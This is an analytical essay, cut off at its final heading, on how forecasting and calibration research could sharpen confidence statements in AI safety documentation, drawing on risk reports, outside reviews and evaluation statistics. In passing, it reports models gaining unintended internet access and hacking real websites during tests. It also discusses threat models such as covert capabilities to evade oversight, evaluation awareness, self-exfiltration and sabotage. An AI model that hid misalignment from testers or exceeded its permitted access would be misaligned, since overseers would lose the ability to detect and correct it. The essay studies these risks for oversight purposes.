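# Stating calibrated confidence in AI safety evaluations: what forecasting research implies for model documentation

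## Model documentation and the confidence it expresses

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release and publish documents about the results. In these documents, a developer states how safe it believes a model is and, usually in words such as "low" or "unlikely", how sure it is. Forecasting researchers have spent decades studying how to score the confidence people state, whether training makes it more accurate, and how to combine the judgements of several experts. Their methods might also make the confidence in AI developers' documents more accurate, depending on what sorts of claims the documents contain, who makes them, and whether anyone can later find out if they were right.

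### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

"Model documentation" here means the papers a developer publishes to describe a model and its testing. The oldest type is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed it as a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its test results under various conditions, for instance separately for people of different ages, sexes or skin types. The paper's two sample cards covered a model that detects smiling faces in images and one that detects toxic comments. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues that found the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

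A system card covers the whole product a customer uses: the model, its interface, standing instructions, filters and monitoring. Any of these can make the product safer or more dangerous. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system. Developers of the most capable models now publish a long technical report as the system card for each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Developers use the labels loosely, though. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards beside a model card for an image classifier and several addenda.

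The risk report is the newest type. Anthropic released a trial version in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. Unlike a system card, which accompanies one release, a risk report covers all the company's public models and some that it uses only internally, along with their safeguards, and argues for an overall level of risk.

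Anthropic's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the risk report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it, and they also decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will deploy or develop next. Anthropic commits to a full outside review at least when a report both covers a model above a high capability threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

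Independent figures are scarce for every kind of test result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Among groups of results that several organisations had reported, 51.9% showed differences above the researchers' 5% threshold.

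Model documentation has several kinds of readers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe organisations that adopt an AI system and use the limitations in its card to decide where to add filters or a human check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Commentators work through new cards section by section, as Mowshowitz (2026) did for OpenAI's November 2026 card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Journalists look for the main conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised one risk level from "very low" to "low". Many people who rely on a risk report will probably see only ratings like these.

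Developers also base large decisions on the same judgements. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its internal rules. It encrypted the stored copies of the model, extended monitoring to everything the model did with software tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Governments have an interest in these judgements too. Anthropic uses the compliance framework behind its system card tests to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act.

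### Three kinds of safety statement

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a measured rate, a judgement about a capability threshold and an overall level of risk. Each needs a different kind of confidence statement.

The measured rate comes from a test in which Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted the responses that did not help with the harm. The result was 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 percentage points. Such a margin usually describes how much the rate might change if testers repeated the test with other requests of the same type. It suits a measured rate, but it does not show whether the requests resemble those of real users or whether the tested set-up matches the product. The same model scored 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer website, where it runs with extra safety instructions. OpenAI builds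 some of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. A claim about ordinary use therefore also needs the developer's estimate of how likely the rate there is to fall within a given range.

Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its "CB-2" threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. No single test is decisive, so Anthropic's assessors weighed several kinds of evidence, including ratings from experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. The biologists' median rating of the model's help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert has yet placed any model at the level of a world-leading specialist. The assessors also considered weaknesses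 such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of original ideas. Because the model either crosses the threshold or does not, the uncertainty should be expressed as a single probability that the judgement is correct, not as a margin of error. Anthropic's phrase "some uncertainty" leaves that probability unclear, since it could mean 65% or 95%.

Readers also cannot infer the probability from the developer's safeguards, because a careful company could adopt the same ones at a probability of 20% or 90%. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses a lower threshold, which concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons. It protects its recent models as if they had crossed that threshold. OpenAI likewise tightened its safeguards after deciding that Astra *might* reach the Critical level.

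The overall level of risk is a different sort of claim because it is already a statement about probability. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, as "low rather than very low". A reader needs to know what range of probabilities "low" covers, over what period and for what amount of harm, and how sure the developer is that the true probability lies in that range, but the single word "low" has to express both the range and the confidence.

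### Credence, calibration and the quality of evidence

A person's credence in a claim is the probability that expresses how strongly they believe it. Someone with a credence of 80% is as sure of the claim as of drawing a red ball from a bag that holds 80 red balls and 20 white ones. People can have credences in claims that nobody could test by repetition, such as that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold. A company has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a credence in model documentation has to belong to the people who wrote or approved the document.

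Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If assessors give 80% to each of fifty claims and forty hold, they are well calibrated at that level. If only thirty hold, they are overconfident. The outcome of a single claim is very little evidence of calibration, because even a well-calibrated assessor's 80% claims fail about one time in five.

This is difficult for developers because they issue few headline verdicts. Anthropic's policy covers four main categories of catastrophic risk, so a report every three to six months yields between eight and sixteen a year. These verdicts are also not independent. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic again judged that a model lacked CB-2 capabilities, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. If the earlier judgement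 was wrong, the later one probably is too, so the two provide less evidence about calibration than two independent judgements would. A track record would have to draw on smaller claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August contains many of these, because its argument about misalignment is built from numbered claims with wordings such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

Confidence that a claim is true is easy to confuse with the size of a risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separates the two, rating the danger from new chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". "Low" describes the size of the risk, and "substantial uncertainty" describes the company's confidence in that estimate.

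The quality of the evidence is separate from both. The same report put the risk from automated research at "very low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgment rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. A reader may agree with "very low" and still think the survey is weak evidence for it. Weak evidence should usually make assessors less confident, but readers can tell whether it did only if the document states the confidence and the evidence separately.

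The overall risk depends partly on how confident the assessors are in their estimate. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and thinks that if this is wrong the chance is 1 in 10. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.00595. That is about 6 in 1,000, nearly six times the figure the developer thinks most likely, and most of it comes from the 5% doubt. A risk level can therefore rise because the assessors have become less sure, even if their best guess has not changed. Anthropic attributed its change from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A reader who saw only the two labels could not tell whether the uncertainty or the best guess had increased.

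The same documents also use "calibration" to describe a model's confidence in its own answers, which a large separate literature studies. Anthropic lists "poor technical calibration" among the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1. Its testers found that the model presented optimistic plans and gave yield and dose figures that proved to be guesses. A model's confidence in its answers differs from the developer's confidence in its report about the model. For example, assessors may be right to be 90% sure that a model overstates its certainty. From here on, "confidence" means that of the people and organisations who report on models.

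### The argument for borrowing from forecasting research

The case for applying forecasting methods to model documentation has four premises.

1. Developers can put safety claims in a form that someone can later check.
2. People can learn to state their confidence accurately, or procedures can correct what they state.
3. The skill carries over to claims about AI models.
4. Developers have reason to report what they believe.

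If all four hold, the confidence that developers document would become more accurate.

The first premise looks easy to meet for a measured rate, which other testers can measure again, and much harder to meet for a claim that a model cannot "functionally substitute" for a scarce specialist. If claims can't be checked, they can't be scored, and assessors get no feedback to learn from. The second premise is about people and methods in general, and forecasting researchers have tested it directly, though mostly on other subjects. The argument therefore needs the third premise, because an analyst who has become well calibrated about elections may have gained nothing that helps with judging a new model.

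The fourth premise concerns motive, which forecasting skill cannot replace. The executives who approve a risk report also decide on deployment, and their company earns money from the models it deploys. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic had disclosed a decline in safety on some tests without drawing attention to it, under a reassuring headline. Even if a company's staff are very well calibrated, it could publish a vaguer or milder word than they would choose. Forecasting methods would then improve what the company knows without changing the confidence it publishes.

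## How developers state risk levels, and what outside reviewers objected to

Since October 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its models will take harmful actions on their own, and the outside evaluator METR has reviewed three of these ratings. The reports and reviews show how Anthropic arrives at a rating such as "low" and how much of its argument METR accepts.

### One scale for several different claims

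In the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Bowman and colleagues put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic described the risk as "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. In August, it raised the level to "low" in a report on Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, Model 2. It kept that level in its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

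Anthropic ranks these levels without saying how much risk each one represents. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic explained "very low but not negligible" by writing that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to later catastrophes, but "significant" is also undefined. The August report's definitions, which Mowshowitz goes through term by term in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cover words that describe kinds of misalignment and harm, such as "pervasive" and "severe". Mowshowitz did not think there was a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, and so called the conclusion "kind of vibey". The September card's phrase, "low rather than very low", gives only the order of the two levels, so the step between them could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50.

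Anthropic also changed what the risk level covered. The pilot report examined nine "pathways", or routes by which a model's actions could lead to a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's control. The report on Opus 4.6 examined eight, leaving out the pathway about leaks that sabotage the developer. In that report Anthropic still counted "innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as part of the threat, but by August it had excluded honest mistakes, as Mowshowitz notes. It had also renamed the category from "Sabotage", the heading in its February risk report, to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". A narrower category should carry less risk, so the step up to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's view of the original danger changed.

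The main change in August 2026 was between "low" and "very low" risk, yet even well-informed readers mix up the two. In the summary of its 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk was "low", but in the body it agreed that the risk was "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, says the risk from automated research stayed at "low", although METR had read the February report as arguing for "very low".

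Anthropic also corrected an old rating after disclosing that one of its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. Mowshowitz reports that it raised its February risk rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made the change because it had learned that an assumption about the filter behind the old rating was false, although no catastrophe had happened. An outsider could have checked that assumption much more easily than the rating itself.

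### From eight claims to one level

The August report contains the most explicit reasoning in the series. Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the total catastrophic harm to expect from it after safeguards have done their work, where "expect" means weighting each possible harm by its probability. It then separates three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think its models probably have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should have revealed it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

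risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic uses the headings of its numbered claims to give most of these factors a likelihood term, a word or phrase that stands for a probability.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | How much harm would follow? | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
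| Known | Probably, by definition | "Low" expected harm (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No claim of its own | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Included in Claim 4 | "Low" expected harm (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Three more claims support the calculation. Claim 1 is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight undetected. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the danger well enough. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low".

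Anthropic bases the strongest term in the table, "very unlikely", on four weaker judgements about unknown pervasive misalignment. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and its tests of the finished models. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with training designed to produce misbehaviour and its review of how it trained these particular models. Several independent reasons to doubt misalignment can justify more confidence than any one of them, but these four are only partly independent, because a model that could hide its behaviour well would weaken more than one. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

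The same dependence affects the multiplication. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it has them, the chance of hidden pervasive misalignment is 10% and the chance that safeguards fail is 90%. If it lacks them, those chances are 1% and 25%. Averaged over both cases, the chance of misalignment is 1.9% and the chance that safeguards fail is 31.5%, and multiplying these averages gives 0.6%. The correct figure is about 1.1%, which comes from calculating each case separately and adding the results (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.25). Multiplying the averages misses almost half the risk in this example because the same hidden ability raises both chances.

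Mowshowitz similarly objects to Claim 6. He argues that if the model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, Anthropic's checks have already failed to detect it, so the company should not expect its safeguards to contain it. He concedes that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim, but thinks Anthropic doesn't sufficiently account for how badly it would have to misunderstand the model in that case.

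Anthropic concluded from its claims that the risk from its eight pathways was "very low", but raised the rating to "low" because its uncertainty had increased. It added that its arguments would probably still support "very low". Whether more uncertainty should raise a risk level is a separate question. Mowshowitz doubts that the claims support "very low" even before that adjustment. The total includes engineered misalignment, which Claim 8 rates as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". Anthropic could answer that "low" means less risk in Claim 8 than it does as an overall rating, but it would need to define both uses.

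The August report's section on automated research has firmer markers. The danger is that AI models speed up AI development so much that nobody can keep it safe. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI contributed, which the company treats as an early warning, well short of the runaway acceleration it fears most. It judged that its models had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes it as "less confident in this assessment". Anthropic also ran CoBench, a test of how many of the company's past technical problems a model can trace to their cause. Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Readers may doubt the 85% figure, but they can see how far Model 2 is from it and check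 the next report against it. The misalignment claims have no comparable number in their headings.

### Agreement with the conclusion and doubts about the argument

METR rates each major claim in a risk report in three ways. "Adequacy of information" concerns whether Anthropic presents its evidence clearly and has left out anything it could easily have shared. "Analytical rigor" concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the report is calibrated about the strength of its own evidence. The third rating is METR's own agreement with the claim. For the first two, the possible ratings in the March 2026 review were "sufficient", "significant issue(s)" and "critical issue(s)". (In 2025 METR called the middle rating "non-critical".)

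METR defines the severity of a problem by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A critical issue makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. METR can therefore agree with a risk rating even if it finds the reasoning weak, provided it has other grounds for the rating.

The 2025 review was the more favourable of the first two. METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways and rated the rigour of each as sufficient. A previous version of the review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

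Several of METR's objections in 2025 concerned precision. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR asked Anthropic to specify how complex, for instance by giving the length of task that a model could not complete while concealing what it was doing. It also asked Anthropic to identify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would overturn the conclusion. Anthropic made a more specific claim elsewhere in the pilot, that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks needing more than "tens of minutes" of independent work. METR thought that an expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let the model reliably complete hour-long software tasks. An experiment could have settled that disagreement.

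METR found less of this kind of precision in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. The later review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it gave the argument for that conclusion a "significant issue(s)" rating for rigour. It gave the same rating to three of the eight pathways and only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about them. METR marked its agreement as "uncertain" on one of the four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

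METR's main objections were that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakened the evidence of good behaviour, and that Anthropic had given very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. That evidence came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic staff, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities. The report also contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Outsiders could have tested a prediction such as "the model will fail at most software tasks that take an expert two days".

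METR's review also raised an issue that it called minor. Anthropic had found "no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in Opus 4.6, although internal and external tests had turned up some clearly misaligned actions. METR pointed out that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how frequent misbehaviour would have to be, or of what kind, to count as such evidence. METR called the issue minor because it was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, but it is one of the report's most serious gaps for judging Anthropic's calibration. If Anthropic doesn't state how much misbehaviour would count against its claim, it can keep the claim whatever the next test finds.

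The report did list the assumptions that would have to stay true for its assessment to apply to Anthropic's next models. METR approved of most of them and proposed adding the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own. An outsider with the right access could check a condition like that. Mowshowitz made a similar request in August, when Anthropic wrote that it would invest in protection against one pathway "if required". He asked Anthropic to say in advance what would make it required and what the company would then do.

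METR also changed its own estimates after learning more about one of Anthropic's experiments. The experiment had suggested that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at quietly completing suspicious side tasks when told to. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

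### Evidence that arrived after the release

METR's agreement in March was based partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability, which Anthropic could not have known when it released the model. METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident.

How much a few weeks without a visible incident should reassure a reviewer depends on how a dangerous model would behave. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in its first weeks, while a safe one never would. If the weeks pass without one, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 5%. But a dangerous model that waits for a better opportunity would also cause no incident in those weeks, so quiet weeks do almost nothing to rule it out. They are also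 weaker evidence if nobody would notice an incident. Mowshowitz objects that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

In May 2026, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported this, and it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 after the release, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field.

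The staff survey was again the main weakness. METR criticised its small sample, its coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and noted that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it. After Anthropic proposed changes to the report, METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* but kept the verdict that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

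A headline such as "outside reviewers agree that risk is very low" would be accurate for both reviews but misleading about what the reviewers had endorsed. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right both times, but its stated confidence should be judged by the evidence the company had when it published.

### The reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed the August report in two parts, with very different access for each. One part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's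 methods while affirming that the risk is low.

Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its review of the risks from automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But Anthropic had judged that those models had not crossed the early-warning threshold, and METR thought it "plausible" that they already had.

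This looks like the clearest disagreement in the series, but the wording doesn't show how large it is. Suppose Anthropic's assessors were 70% sure that the models had not crossed the threshold, which would fit "less confident". METR's reviewers might have put the chance that the models had crossed it at 30%, which is high enough to call plausible. The two organisations would then have agreed exactly. But if Anthropic meant a 95% chance that the models had not crossed the threshold and METR meant a 60% chance that they had, the two disagreed sharply.

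Readers cannot easily work out the answer from the evidence, either. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

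Secrecy had mattered much less in the earlier reviews. In March METR reported that redacted information had little influence on its conclusions, and judged that disclosing the five redacted passages would not have improved public understanding much. The public had to take more of the reviewers' judgement on trust by November, when the reviewers knew more about the company than before.

### Developers that commit to less

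Anthropic published an overall risk rating that reviewers could criticise, while some other developers list evidence without combining it into one. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compares several documents on "loss-of-control" risk, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It rates Meta's safety report for its Muse Spark model as notably better than OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, because Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment. OpenAI's card contained substantial evidence on the subject, including about monitoring, but readers have to combine it themselves to estimate how worried OpenAI was. When a developer states no overall risk level, nobody can later show that the level was overconfident.

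OpenAI takes definite positions on whether its models reach capability thresholds, as in its "Critical" verdict on GPT-6 Astra. But such verdicts do not give the probability of harm with safeguards in place, which Anthropic's ratings are meant to express.

An overall rating also has the problem that readers may not know what went into it. Redwood's main concern is misalignment that spreads between copies of a model while people are using it. Redwood praises Anthropic for analysing this danger in its risk report on Mythos, and largely agrees with the analysis. But the later sections of the report, including the overall risk assessment, never refer back to it. If Anthropic left the danger out of its final judgement, the overall risk level it gave was too low by the amount of risk the danger adds.

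Anthropic has been careful about how much it claims, starting with the name of its pilot report. It published the document as a "risk report", although the first author, Sam Bowman, gave a talk about it titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas a risk report can leave open whether the estimated level of risk is acceptable. The milder name also suited a first attempt, which Bowman and colleagues described as practice for obligations the company might face later.

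The August report gives more direct reasons for caution in its list of limitations. Anthropic warns that its models may have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. It also says that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Any of the four could make the main argument wrong without the company's tests revealing it. Anthropic gives no probability for any of them in its headings, so readers cannot tell how much each one contributed to the move from "very low" to "low".

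Anthropic gives no figure for the likelihood that automated research will have very large impacts. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company explains that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It says only that such impacts are "at least plausible" if AI comes to automate nearly everything that people do in research. Disagreement is a fair reason not to publish one number as the company's view, but Anthropic could still have published the range of its assessors' answers. Readers would then have known whether those answers differed by a few percentage points or by a factor of a hundred.

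## What error bars on a safety test measure and what they leave out

Anthropic reports error margins for individual test results, such as a 94.67% rate of safe responses to harmful requests, plus or minus 0.73 percentage points. Such a margin covers only chance variation in which requests were chosen and how the model answered, so even a correct margin can leave readers far too confident in a claim about real use.

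### From a pass rate to an interval

Other sciences have standard methods for calculating these margins. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that researchers who test language models had largely ignored them, and set out how to apply them. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. Testers want to know the model's pass rate across the whole pool, and they estimate it from the questions they drew. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate. For answers that either pass or fail, the formula is:

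standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of requests. If a model responds safely to 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 93.6% to 96.4%. Because of the square root, testers need four times as many requests to halve the margin of error.

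The "95%" describes how reliable the method is. If many testers each drew their own 1,000 requests and calculated an interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate for the pool. (Forecasting researchers can also score a single interval once someone has measured the true rate.)

The standard error formula breaks down when a model never fails, which is the result developers most want to report. If a model passes all 300 trials, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, as if the test had proved the model perfectly safe. Testers can instead find the highest failure rate, r, at which 300 passes in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives an r of about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials. A failure rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests, so a perfect score on 300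 trials is weak evidence about a product with millions of users. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 in the same way, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for 1 in a million, about 3 million.

Unlike a confidence interval, a credence depends on what the assessor believed before the test. A simple starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the credence that the true rate is below r is then 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹. For 300 trials and a rate of 1%, this is 95%. The match with the confidence interval depends on the uniform prior, which few assessors would hold, because it gives only a 1% chance to a failure rate below 1% before the test.

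### Related questions and comparisons between models

The basic formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests contain groups of related ones. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 questions carry less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

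clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high together or low together, the sum is positive and the correction increases the standard error. For MGSM, it increased from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

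Safety tests can have the same problem. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages. If many of them were translations of each other and the company's margin ignored this, a correction as large as MGSM's would widen the margin from 0.73 to about 1.4 points. The effect on a perfect score can be even greater. If the 300 trials were 30 scenarios reworded ten times each, and rewording never changed the outcome, the testers would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%.

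A model's answers vary partly at random. Asking each question several times averages out that randomness but gives no information about questions the testers did not ask. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repeats reduces it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness, to get steadier results, because doing so can change the behaviour that the testers want to measure.

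Many safety claims compare two models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. Suppose an old model fails 30 of 1,000 requests and a new one fails 20. If testers treat the two results as unrelated, the improvement is 1 percentage point, plus or minus 1.4, which could easily be luck. But if 18 of those failures were on the same requests, the models differed on only 14 requests, and the new model did better on 12 of them. The paired calculation gives a margin of 0.7 points, enough to conclude that the new model is safer on this kind of request. Developers usually have both sets of answers already, so the paired calculation takes almost no extra work.

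### What current guidance asks evaluators to report

The most detailed reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It asks developers to report a measure of uncertainty and the number of times they ran each test. It also asks them to name the exact model version, describe any active safeguards, and state whether they compared an automated grader with human graders.

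Several items on the checklist concern how developers draw conclusions from scores. Developers should state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, what evidence would disprove their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body and including its statement in the report. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every item with a badly designed test.

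The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a broader draft guide in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who evaluate models. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft asks for confidence intervals or standard errors and for suitably qualified claims. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST researchers tested a statistical method that also estimates each question's difficulty. Across 22 models and three benchmarks, they found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler approaches.

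In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, issued shared guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* asks for standard errors or intervals with every result, several trials per question, and full records of the model's answers. But it mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of how likely models are to behave in certain ways, and tests of safeguards, including whether models refuse requests. It therefore does not cover Anthropic's 94.67% figure.

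Anthropic's November recommendations do address such tests. The company defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including when the user means no harm, such as when someone asks about the right dose of a drug. It warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

Published reports fall well short of these standards. Reuel and colleagues audited published results and found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting that others would need to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same test, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Without these settings, readers cannot tell whether two testers' scores differ by chance or because they ran the test differently.

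### Errors that the interval ignores

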